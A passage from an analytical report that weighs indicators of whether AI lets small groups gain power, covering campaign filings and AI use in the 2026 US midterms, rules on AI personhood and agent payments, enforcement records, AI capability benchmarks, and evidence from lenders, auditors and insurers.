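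A one-point effect would also be hard to detect. With the same 5-point spread between districts, a study would need about 390 campaigns in each group for an 80 percent chance of finding it, and the House has only 435 races. Detecting a 3-point effect would take about 44 campaigns in each group. State legislatures offer a larger sample, with roughly 6,000 seats up for election in a typical even-numbered year, though disclosure rules vary by state. An organization that gives campaigns AI tools could learn still more by choosing the recipients by lottery, so that campaigns with and without the tools otherwise differ only by chance.

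The comparison should also record the number of paid staff. If AI lets three people run a campaign that used to need twelve and get the same share of the vote, small groups will have gained power, but the margins won't change.

### What campaign filings reveal

The test depends on knowing which campaigns used AI, and federal filings are a poor guide. Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ seçim kampanyalarının içinde* (2026), an article in a Turkish business newspaper, reports that 39 candidates for Congress disclosed payments to OpenAI before the midterms. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, paid the most of any candidate, about $3,260 since 2025. The Republican National Committee paid about $9,700. If all 39 candidates had spent as much as Lawler, the total would be about $127,000, or 0.015 percent of the $851.9 million that congressional candidates spent in 2025 alone.

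Campaign filings can easily omit such small payments. Federal campaigns have to itemize payments to a recipient only once they total more than $200 in an election cycle. A $20 monthly subscription passes that limit in its eleventh month, so a ten-month campaign need never list it. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, deepfakes and super PACs* found a $191.88 payment for a transcription service, also below the limit, in the filings of Collin Allred's suspended Senate campaign in Texas. AI use may also be missing from the filings if a staff member pays for a chatbot personally, or if a consultant uses one and bills for "digital services." Consultants told Ekonomim that the filings understate how many campaigns use AI.

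AI might help small teams because it is cheap, but that also makes spending a bad measure of how much they use it. A short questionnaire sent to every campaign after the election would be a better source. It would ask which tasks AI did and how many hours those tasks used to take. Campaigns would have some reason to answer falsely, since voters trust political messages less when they know AI produced them.

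Filings show more about payroll because they list wages by recipient. But a payment to a consulting firm does not show how many people the firm assigned, so outsourcing can hide the number of people working for a campaign, as it can for a company. Vendor totals can also mislead. According to *2024 Campaign Tech & Digital Spending*, an analysis of FEC data, payments to fundraising platforms such as ActBlue and WinRed can reflect the donations passing through them rather than the platforms' income.

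The published totals are also provisional. Womack's and Broderick's figures stop in mid-October, before the weeks when campaigns usually spend fastest. Reports covering the period to November 23 were due on December 3. News reports can also differ from the filings. NewsChannel 5 reported that Broderick had raised $45,000, less than half of the $94,217 in her FEC reports.

Filing false campaign reports is a crime, but enforcement has weakened. At the end of 2025 the FEC had only two of its six members, too few to make major decisions, and a growing backlog of cases, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Five Storylines for Campaigners to Watch in 2026* (2025). The FEC was still publishing campaigns' reports.

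### How far campaigns use AI

Surveys cover AI use that filings miss. The American Association of Political Consultants' *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 213 of its members. Fifty-seven percent used AI for work every day, up from 34 percent a year earlier. Thirteen percent actively used AI agents, and another quarter had experimented with them. Daily AI use was 64 percent among Republicans and 49 percent among Democrats.

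Large firms used the most advanced AI tools more than small firms did. At firms with more than 25 employees, 61 percent of members had company-wide or custom AI tools, compared with 14 percent at firms with five or fewer. The gap in agent use was smaller, at 49 percent for the larger firms and 33 percent for the smaller ones, and could be due to chance because the two groups had about 60 and 80 respondents. There is no sign in the survey that small firms are overtaking large ones.

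The survey also misses the campaigns most relevant here, those in which one or two people use AI themselves. More than half of the respondents owned or were partners in consulting firms, while Womack and Broderick, according to The Connector, both resisted consultants who wanted them to run expensive, ad-heavy campaigns.

The most detailed example of a small technical team comes from a congressional race in California's June 2026 primary. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in technology for progressive campaigns, reports that two engineers built the campaign's own software for canvassing, phone calls, events and data analysis. The campaign knocked on more than 500,000 doors and made 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. Staff could ask Claude questions about the results in plain language. Higher Ground Labs argues that campaigns with similar budgets could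 not have done this two years earlier.

In one campaign, two engineers replaced a software vendor, but canvassers still went door to door. If a canvasser manages 20 doors an hour, knocking on 500,000 doors takes 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. Another campaign's volunteers built a canvassing app in weeks, and its roughly 200 users reached 14,000 doors, about 70 each. Higher Ground Labs does not say whether either campaign won, and its business depends on demand for such tools.

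Phone calls could change faster, because a machine can make them. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, a Republican operative says to expect AI agents that call voters and try to persuade them. If those agents worked as well as volunteers, a handful of people could run a phone campaign that now needs thousands. An early sign would be a rise in useful conversations per paid or volunteer hour, which campaigns could measure months before an election.

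The largest visible increase in AI use has been in advertising, but mainly among well-funded campaigns. By October 11, 2026, campaigns and outside groups had spent $137 million on 220 ads made at least partly with AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks election advertising. The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70 percent of the ads didn't disclose their use of AI. Republicans and their allies accounted for 88 percent of the spending.

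The average cost was about $620,000 per ad, nearly seven times Broderick's reported spending. Most of that presumably paid for showing the ads. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports one ad maker's estimate that AI can cut the cost of filming an elaborate scene from $2 million to $200,000, but that saving would not have helped a candidate who could not afford airtime. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, thinks cheaper production could still let candidates with small budgets make videos and get attention they would otherwise miss (UA.News, *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads*, 2026). That seems most plausible online, where a video can spread without paid airtime.

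AI could also help small campaigns that don't use it themselves, because voters may ask chatbots about candidates. In polling cited by Higher Ground Labs, 15 percent of voters planned to do so. Chatbots that searched the web listed every candidate in California's crowded race for governor, and they drew on free sources such as local news and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. A candidate with no advertising budget can fill in a Ballotpedia questionnaire, as Broderick did. Nobody has shown that chatbots sent her any voters, but a test that compares only the campaigns' own use of AI would miss any such effect.

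### Invented supporters

A campaign can use AI to fake popularity cheaply until the votes are counted. AI can invent any number of supporters with names, faces and opinions, and one person can run many accounts, as the owners of Moltbook's agents do. These supporters cannot vote, but they may attract people who can, because journalists cover candidates who seem to be rising, donors prefer candidates with a chance of winning, and voters worry less about wasting their votes on such candidates.

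Most consultants surveyed by the AAPC disapprove of a campaign using AI to invent voters and present them as "typical supporters." Without a disclosure, 91 percent called this unethical, down from 96 percent in 2025, although a change that small could be due to chance. With a disclosure, 69 percent did. The question measures attitudes, not behavior, and an anonymous operator with no professional reputation would have less reason to hold back.

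Other signs of support can also be faked. Someone could give a campaign $50,000 as 10,000 donations of $5 under invented names. The money would stay on the campaign's side, as in wash trading, except for a processing fee of perhaps 4 percent, so the appearance of 10,000 small donors would cost about $2,000. Giving in another person's name is a federal crime, but small donations attract less scrutiny than large ones.

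Republican strategists told Axios that they use Aaru, a system that simulates groups of voters with AI agents and asks the agents for their opinions. The strategists consider it fast, cheap and realistic. Polls could mislead in a new way if a campaign published these simulated opinions as an ordinary poll.

Suspicions of fake support can also harm a real winner. After Team Mirai's success, conspiracy theories spread online that its engineers were part of a Chinese influence operation. The vote count shows that the party's supporters were real, but not whether someone manipulated them.

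For an early reading, analysts should therefore look for support that takes a real person some effort, such as officially verified signatures, volunteers who turn up, and votes in smaller elections. Womack decided she could win after watching Democrats do better than expected in the 2025 special elections. Low-budget wins in primaries and special elections could give a similar warning about small teams, months before a general election.

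Small elections are easier to win with little support, however, so the number of voters matters. In 2024 Jason Palmer, a little-known challenger to President Biden, used AI avatars extensively in his campaign and won the Democratic contest in American Samoa, according to The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025). Ninety-one people voted, and he won by 11 votes.

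## The pace of rules on identity and AI agents

In January 2026, two Tennessee legislators made the case for a bill that excludes AI, algorithms and machines from the legal definition of a "person" but leaves corporations in it. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions chatbots on election ballots, companies that had appointed robots as chief executives, and people, some of them teenagers, who died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots. The bill became law that April. If officials write such rules because they see software or tiny groups doing what only established organizations used to do, counting them might reveal that change.

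Officials also learn things that published statistics leave out, because banks report suspicious transfers to them, customers complain, and new firms ask whether they need a license. Existing rules can stop working when the actors change. A bank checks passports because it expects its customers to be people who each open only a few accounts. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's notes on a meeting held that June, points out that software can create millions of crypto wallets in seconds. When checks fail in this way, regulators have to write new ones, which leaves a dated public record that a small group cannot forge.

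### What prompts a rule

A new rule can mean that small groups are gaining power, that they are about to lose it, or that officials are reacting to something else.

Stablecoins are a fairly good example of officials responding to a new ability, because they let people move large sums across borders, which once took a bank or a network of couriers. In June 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, and four bank regulators proposed requiring stablecoin issuers to identify their customers. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) cites scammers, drug traffickers and North Korean IT workers who use stablecoins. But the new ability came from the tokens, and the proposal would have made just as much sense without AI agents.

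Other rules would reduce what small groups can do. Participants at the June meeting thought that merchants might eventually accept only certified agents, much as card companies require merchants to meet a security standard. Suppose a government made such a certificate compulsory and it cost $500,000 a year. That would be $100 per employee for a firm of 5,000 and $50,000 per employee for a firm of ten. The rule would be a sign that agents had become important, but it would also make them too expensive for many small groups.

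Some rules that mention AI were written mainly for other reasons. A bill in Washington State would deny legal status to AI, but its sponsor was responding to a vote in Everett that gave legal rights to a river. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the bill lists AI alongside atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and the weather. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri contain the same list of 11 categories, copied from a Utah law. Treating the three bills and the Utah law as four separate signs of concern about AI would mean counting one text four times.

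Publicity explains some of the rest. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Cody Maynard, who sponsored a similar bill in Oklahoma, mentions stories of people trying to marry AI companions. Publicity may also have helped Tennessee's bill pass. It was introduced in February 2025, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, but became law only in April 2026, three months after its sponsors promoted it by citing chatbots on ballots and robot chief executives.

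A lack of new rules is just as hard to interpret, because it can have causes unrelated to how much power AI gives anyone. Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after April 21. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) connects the state's lack of AI rules to the president's order that states should not stifle the technology. Maynard said he would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas, but that he gets only eight bills a year.

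A single new rule on AI agents should barely change an analyst's estimate of whether small groups are gaining power. Suppose such a rule has a 60 percent chance of appearing within a year if they are, and a 50 percent chance if they are not, because publicity and politics produce rules anyway. The likelihood ratio is 1.2. An analyst who began at 10 percent would move to 12 percent after seeing a rule and to 8 percent after a year without one.

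### Older rules that already apply

A search for laws that mention AI agents would miss most of the rules that bind them. In Britain, companies that start payments from other people's bank accounts have needed authorization since 2018, and Clifford Chance reports the view that an agent's operator falls under the same rules. The operator needs no license to choose a product for a customer, unless it is a regulated financial product, but to start the payment it must hold a license or work through a company that does. Similarly, in the United States, FinCEN already classes stablecoin issuers as money transmitters.

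Searching statutes for "agents" can also turn up laws that weren't written with AI agents in mind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviews what they do. The drafters were thinking of simple ordering systems, but someone relying on the search could conclude that legislators regulated AI agents a quarter of a century before x402 appeared.

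By contrast, some new laws that name AI change almost nothing. An AI agent already cannot own assets, make contracts in its own name or bear liability, so a statute denying it personhood mostly confirms existing law and doesn't limit someone who owns a company and has agents run it. Ohio's proposal would go further by making it illegal to appoint an AI system to a management or staff role in a corporation, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025). That might prevent an agent-run business, depending on what courts counted as an appointment. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI very broadly, covering any software that can simulate humanlike learning or problem solving.

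Analysts should check whether each rule names AI agents and, separately, whether it changes what an agent's owner may do. The state personhood laws name AI but hardly change anything for owners, while the British payment rules change what owners may do without naming AI.

### A count of binding rules

A usable count includes only rules that are binding and in force, meaning that someone who breaks one today can face a penalty or a court order. Proposals, rules with a future start date and voluntary standards belong in separate columns, because many of them change or disappear before they bind anyone.

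| Rule | Main dates | Latest known status | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU digital identity wallets | Law in force since May 2024 | Member states must offer a wallet by the end of 2026 | On governments |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | Adopted in May 2024 | Applies from July 2027 | Not yet |
| UK identity checks on company directors and owners | Compulsory for new directors since November 18, 2025 | Transition for existing directors due to end in November 2026 | Yes |
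| UK identity checks on people who file company documents | Planned for spring 2026 | Postponed to November 2026 at the earliest | Not confirmed |
| US reports on companies' owners | Required by a 2022 rule, narrowed in March 2025 | Ended for US companies in August 2026 | Only on some foreign companies |
| US rules for stablecoin issuers under the bank regulator OCC | Final on October 21, 2026 | Take effect on January 18, 2027 | Not yet |
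| US customer identification by stablecoin issuers | Proposed in June 2026 | Still a proposal in early November | No |
| US standards for agent identity | Work announced in February 2026 | Voluntary | No |
| State laws denying AI personhood | Idaho 2022, North Dakota 2023, Utah 2024, Tennessee 2026 | Enacted | Yes |
| Similar bills in Oklahoma and Ohio | Before legislators in 2025 and 2026 | Oklahoma's last moved in April, Ohio's was pending in June | No |
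| Rules written for payments by AI agents | None found | UK government plans to address them | No |

Only the state personhood laws are both in force and explicitly about AI. The Regulatory Review lists nine states that have introduced or enacted such measures, but only four had enacted one. Its late-June article describes Tennessee's bill as pending, although Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI legislation, dates the law to April 23. Idaho's law predates ChatGPT, so AI agents cannot have prompted it.

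None of these laws expires automatically, so the total can fall only if legislators repeal one or a court strikes one down, as the Nonhuman Rights Project is asking a court to do in Utah. A count of new rules per year would be more informative, because it can fall when legislators lose interest.

The European and American identity work could matter more to agents, although none of it is a binding rule on them. One proposal at the June meeting was for a person to give an agent a signed digital credential, which would link its purchases to that person without giving the agent a legal identity. The EU's digital wallets, designed for people and companies, could hold such credentials. The US standards agency, NIST, has been consulting on how agents should identify themselves and prove what their owners have authorized. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will bar crypto companies from keeping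 anonymous accounts, but agents whose operators hold their own keys will still be able to pay without an account at such a company.

### Britain adds identity checks while America removes them

Britain and the United States have recently moved in opposite directions on identifying company owners. Britain made identity checks compulsory for new company directors on November 18, 2025. Companies House (2025), the British company registry, said that date began a 12-month transition for existing directors and for "people with significant control," who usually own more than a quarter of a company. Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*, puts the number of people covered by the transition at 6 to 7 million. By the end of June 2026, only 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of people with significant control had given Companies House a verified identity.

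Menzies (2025), in *Companies House approach to enforcement of identity verification compliance*, explains that each verified person receives a code linking them to their roles in every registered company. Britain could use these codes to count how many companies one person directs, and avoid mistaking a single owner's companies for many small groups.

The United States had begun to collect similar information. A 2022 rule required companies to report the people who ultimately own or control them, and Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* cites an official estimate that it would affect 32.6 million entities. Small businesses sued, and federal courts blocked the requirement for a time. In March 2025, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted US companies. In August 2026,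 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the data US owners had already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, presented the change as an end to red tape for small businesses. The change is almost no evidence of whether small groups are becoming more powerful, but it makes the question harder to answer, because officials could have used the database, which was never public, to find companies with the same owner. A simple tally of rules would also be a crude measure, because four personhood laws that restrict almost nobody would outweigh the loss of one rule that covered 32.6 million entities.

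### Nineteen months without a rule on agent payments

The second measure is the number of months between the first documented use of a new capability and the first day a binding rule applies to it. A short delay might mean that officials took the capability seriously, but it could also mean that a bill happened to be ready.

The delay in regulating agent payments is most naturally measured from May 2025, when Coinbase launched x402. No binding rule specific to these payments appears to be in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, so by December 2026 the delay had reached at least 19 months. Clifford Chance reported in the summer that there was no recognized legal framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. The British Treasury had indicated that its reform of payment law would cover agents, and participants also expected guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority,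 the country's financial regulator.

The starting date is debatable. A launch shows only that a tool exists, and x402 payment records do not identify which payments agents made. In August 2024, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had already announced what he called the first crypto transaction between two AI agents. Counting from that announcement, the delay is 28 months.

The end date makes an even larger difference. The GENIUS Act, the US law on stablecoins, could supply several.

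| Event treated as the first rule | Date | Months after x402's launch |
|---|---|---|
| President signs the GENIUS Act | July 2025 | 2 |
| OCC issues its final rule | October 2026 | 17 |
| OCC's rule takes effect | January 2027 | 20 |
| Issuers must identify customers, if regulators finish that rule in June 2027 | June 2028 | 37 |

The last date is an illustration based on the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), which expects a final rule in 2027 and compliance 12 months later. That date could easily slip. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports that much of the wider work was still at the proposal stage in early November, and the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* (2026) notes that the OCC left anti-money-laundering duties to a separate rule.

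None of these dates marks a response to agent payments. Senators introduced the first version of the GENIUS Act in February 2025, before x402 existed. The customer-identification rule would miss most x402 payers. It would initially cover about 50 issuers and only the customers who deal with them directly, mostly exchanges and other large companies. An agent that pays a website with tokens from its own wallet interacts with the issuer only through an automated contract on the blockchain, and the proposal excludes such interactions. FinCEN argues that a wider rule would in effect require issuers to identify every user of their tokens worldwide, which it says would be nearly impossible.

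The average delay can mislead because some capabilities have no rule yet. For example, three of five capabilities might get rules after 6, 10 and 14 months, while the other two still have none after 30 and 40 months. The average for the three with rules is 10 months, which makes officials look quick. The median for all five is 14 months, which analysts can calculate even though two of the waits are unfinished.

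A long delay may be sensible, since a regulator with limited staff could reasonably have worked on something else. Adjusted x402 volume was only about $1.2 million in May 2026, and Clifford Chance reports that OpenAI had withdrawn its instant-checkout pilot, one of the best-known attempts to let an AI assistant complete purchases.

### Announcements and lobbying

Governments often announce rules long before anyone has to obey them. Britain planned to require identity checks on people who file company documents from spring 2026, but Bristows' *ECCTA update Companies House delays mandatory ID verification* reports a postponement to November at the earliest. Checks on directors became law sooner, but Chambers' *Companies House identity verification and economic crime compliance obligations* expected active enforcement against people who had not complied to begin only by the end of 2026, more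 than a year later.

Companies can influence the number of rules through political spending. LexisNexis reported in September 2025 that the AI industry had recently created three super PACs that could spend more than $100 million, largely on state races, to resist state regulation. If they succeed, the number of rules will fall or stop rising, regardless of what AI agents can do.

Companies can also lobby for rules. An agent provider that already meets a strict security standard would benefit if the law required every competitor to meet it. Some of these interests came up at the June meeting, where one participant wanted relief for new firms with few transactions. There was also concern that regulated institutions would carry the whole burden if the builders of payment protocols stayed outside the rules. Clifford Chance sponsored the meeting and advises clients on financial regulation, so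 it too has a commercial interest in the gaps it describes.

### Enforcement actions as a harder measure

Enforcement actions are harder to produce for show because the agency must name a defendant, document what happened and be ready to defend the case in court. The documents may also include facts that a statute cannot, such as how many people ran an operation, how much money they moved and which work software did. In the case against the founder of Nate, for example, prosecutors described the workers behind the supposed automation. The FDA sent a warning letter to Medvi, a company with two employees.

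Analysts could count the cases each year in which a small group used AI agents to do something the law regulates, such as moving customers' money, and record the number of people involved, including contractors, and the sum at stake in each. Suppose the count rose from 2 cases to 20, and the typical sum per person rose from $100,000 to $5 million. That would be much better evidence that small groups are gaining power than 20 new statutes would be, because each case would involve a group that had used the power.

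The count has to leave out routine penalties. If 1 percent of the 6 million or more people covered by Britain's identity checks were fined for missing the deadline, Companies House would have at least 60,000 cases, nearly all against ordinary directors who forgot.

Even a well-filtered count would lag. Investigations can take years, and an agency without staff or leadership brings few cases, as the FEC's shortage of commissioners suggests. Private lawsuits may come sooner. Participants at the June meeting expected some lawsuits over agents that run up large bills while legitimately doing what a user asked. Amazon had already sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shops on Amazon for its users. But both companies are large or well funded, so the case is evidence about agents, not small groups.

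A low case count is also ambiguous, because some rules change behavior without enforcement. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a 1996 law that barred the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its funds to promote gun control. The law did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 percent. If operators of AI agents were similarly cautious, a strict rule might produce no cases.

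Regulators could make violation counts less ambiguous by publishing how many operators they examined. Ten violations in 50 inspections would suggest a widespread practice, while ten in 5,000 would suggest a rare one. No regulator appears to publish the number of violations or inspections for AI agents.

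## The indicators compared, and which to watch first

Enforcement cases, tax records and election results appear after a group has used its power. Earlier signs come from measures of what AI systems can do, what they cost and who can get them.

### What AI can do, and who can get it

The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon, which is based on more than a hundred software tasks. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, records how long they take, and has an AI agent try each task six times. It then fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and the 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on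 every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By 2026 the test could no longer measure the best models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that the estimates of how long humans take on many of them are guesses. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent. METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The long-run trend is more reliable than the individual measurements, because the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days when METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January.

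METR has since tried harder problems, including much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

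Horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that take four to eight. Extending the line between those two results puts the 50 percent horizon at roughly two hours, a sixth of Cotra's figure for an older model. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments in the agents' favor, and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark scores imply lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers lack the background that a company's own researchers have, and so take longer on the same task.

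The price of a fixed capability is the cost of getting the same job done to the same standard. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. The cost of an acceptable project on the Remote Labor Index is a better guide than the price per word, since a cheaper model may use more words. That cost fell from about $950 to $360 between July and November 2026. Cheaper AI does not reduce the cost of having someone check the work. If checking takes an hour at $50 for each attempt, it adds about $120 to every accepted project, because some attempts are rejected.

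Almost anyone can now afford to use a strong model, but heavy use is expensive. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that a $20 monthly plan includes GPT-6.2 Astra. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Ten people working 250 days a year would spend $6 million a year at the median rate and $57.5 million at the higher rate. OpenAI presumably pays far less than list price for its own models.

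The third measure is the delay before openly released models, which anyone can download and run, match the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, and by April another closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, stood at 157.7. The gap looks larger in points than in months, because about 8 points also separate GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Naam notes that among the models METR has measured, the 80 percent time horizon doubles with about every five index points. At that rate, an 8-point gap would mean that the best open model can handle tasks about a third as long as the best closed model can.

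Other estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about three to seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for visual reasoning. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers the newest open models capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A small group can also fall back on an open model if its supplier raises prices or cuts it off.

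These delays are counted from a closed model's public release, so they miss models that companies keep to themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. If the unreleased models were three months ahead of the public ones, a four-month delay would really be seven months. Outsiders can't measure the unreleased models, and METR could not publish most of what it learned about Anthropic's.

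The Remote Labor Index, capability, price and the open-model delay all change before any business built on those changes can appear. None of them favors small groups by itself, since a large company can buy or download the same models on the same day. Suppose the price of the AI work for a project falls from $10 million to $1 million. A ten-person firm with $2 million to spend goes from no projects to two, while a company with $1 billion goes from 100 to 1,000. The small firm has entered a market that was closed to it, but the gap between them has grown from 100 projects to 998.

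### Ten indicators side by side

The table lists the indicators roughly from earliest to latest. The ratings are judgments. Lead time is how long before a shift in power an indicator would start to move.

| Indicator | What it tracks | Who reports it | Lead time | Relevance | Cost of faking | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | The hardest tasks AI completes | METR, Epoch AI, AI companies | Long | Low | Medium | Large organizations gain just as much |
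| Price of a fixed capability | The cost of getting a given job done | AI companies, testers | Long | Low | Low | Sellers subsidize prices |
| Open-model delay | How soon anyone can run what the leaders had | Epoch AI | Long | Low | Medium | Developers tune open models to public tests |
| Agents' accounts and payments | Money that software moves | Blockchain data companies | Medium | Low | Very low | Wash trading and simple scripts |
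| Share of activity run by agents | Work that nobody approves step by step | Nobody in full; AI companies and testers in part | Medium | Low | Low for companies' own figures | Large organizations own the agents |
| Assets per employee | Wealth under a few people's control | Companies, investors | Medium | Low | Low for valuations, high for audited assets | Passive investing and enthusiasm for AI |
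| Revenue per employee | Output per worker | Companies | Medium | Medium | Low for run rates and headcounts, high for audited revenue | Uncounted contractors and suppliers |
| Rules on identity and agents | How officials respond | Governments | Short | Low | High | Publicity and politics |
| Election wins by small teams | The power to persuade | Election offices, FEC | Short | High | Very high for votes, medium for staff numbers | A national swing |
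| Small firms' share of the economy | Small producers' output against large ones' | Statistical offices | None | High | Very high | Changes in outsourcing |

AI capability scores are moderately hard to fake. Companies can tune models to a test, but METR and Scale Labs keep many of their tasks private. A seller can fake a low price just by charging less than the service costs to provide.

Payments attributed to agents show up on the ledger early, but faking one costs a fraction of a cent, and few seem to come from agents. The share of activity run by agents has a low relevance rating because nobody records who owns the agents.

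Assets per employee rates lower than revenue per employee because some companies had very high assets per employee long before capable AI, and because revenue per employee relates more directly to the work itself. Revenue per employee still gets only a medium rating, because Medvi's figure looks ordinary once its partners' workers are counted, and Meta's figure matches those of the AI start-ups.

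New rules are hard for a small group to fake, but officials also write them for reasons unrelated to small groups' power. Election wins are highly relevant because office brings state power, but elections are years apart and a national swing can produce many wins at once.

Small firms' share is the best measure of a relative gain and is nearly impossible to fake. But the data appear many months after the fact, and a handful of extraordinary companies would barely change the share.

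Early readings in the table tend to be easy to fake or only loosely connected to power because they can change before anybody has relied on the group. Late readings change only after customers pay or voters vote, which takes time and is hard to stage. Rules are an exception because they come late and still provide little information. The Remote Labor Index is another because it moves early and is hard to fake, although it is only weakly related to who holds power.

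### Evidence from people with something to lose

Later indicators are more reliable, but analysts can get some of that reliability sooner by looking for someone who loses money or authority if a small group proves less capable than it appears. A bank that lends for a year at 10 percent interest, and would recover nothing after a default, breaks even only if the chance of repayment is at least 91 percent. A venture investor who hopes to get thirty times the money back breaks even if the chance of success is a little over 3 percent. A loan therefore means that the lender is fairly sure of the group, while a venture investor may back a group that will probably fail.

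| Evidence | Who loses if the group falls short | Do data exist? | What someone could still fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | The auditor, and executives who sign | Public for listed companies, patchy for private ones | Headcount, by using agencies |
| Tax receipts | An owner who pays tax on false profits | Yes, but confidential | Sales matched by equally false costs |
| Unsecured credit | The lender | Yes in the euro area, but confidential | Creditworthiness that really comes from a guarantor |
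| Insurance cover | The insurer | Mostly private | Breadth of cover, if exclusions remove the main risks |
| Licenses | The regulator that approved the group | Public registers | Staffing, by relying on another firm's license |
| Large contracts | The customer | Public for many government contracts | Who does the work, by using subcontractors |

Audits miss some of the companies that matter most for tracking this shift. A private British company is usually exempt from audit if it meets two of three conditions: at most £15 million in revenue, £7.5 million in assets, and 50 employees. A ten-person company with £500 million in revenue could therefore be exempt if it held few assets. Governments could close this gap by requiring an audit above a certain revenue, regardless of headcount.

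Tax makes it expensive to invent profits. A US company that invented $10 million in profit would owe $2.1 million in federal tax at the 21 percent rate. But a company that invented $10 million in sales and $10 million in costs would owe nothing extra. Tax offices also hold payroll records, so they could calculate revenue per employee for every firm.

The European Central Bank's (ECB) AnaCredit database covers loans to companies that owe a bank €25,000 or more. It records collateral and, for many borrowers, the number of employees. The ECB could therefore publish unsecured credit per employee for firms of each size without identifying anyone. It would have to screen out loans guaranteed by a founder or a rich parent company.

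The best public source may be Form ADV, which larger US investment advisers file every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It reports how much money a firm manages and how many employees it has, so anyone can calculate assets per employee for thousands of firms. The employee count excludes clerical workers, and advisers can outsource administration and compliance. Most of the money also belongs to clients, not to the advisers.

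Insurance would be very informative if insurers published their policies. An insurer that covers a five-person firm for $100 million in errors by its AI agents has presumably examined how those agents work. The policy is much weaker evidence if it excludes losses caused by AI. For government contracts, analysts should count payments made, because a contract with a $500 million ceiling may lead to only $5 million in orders.

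### When several readings agree

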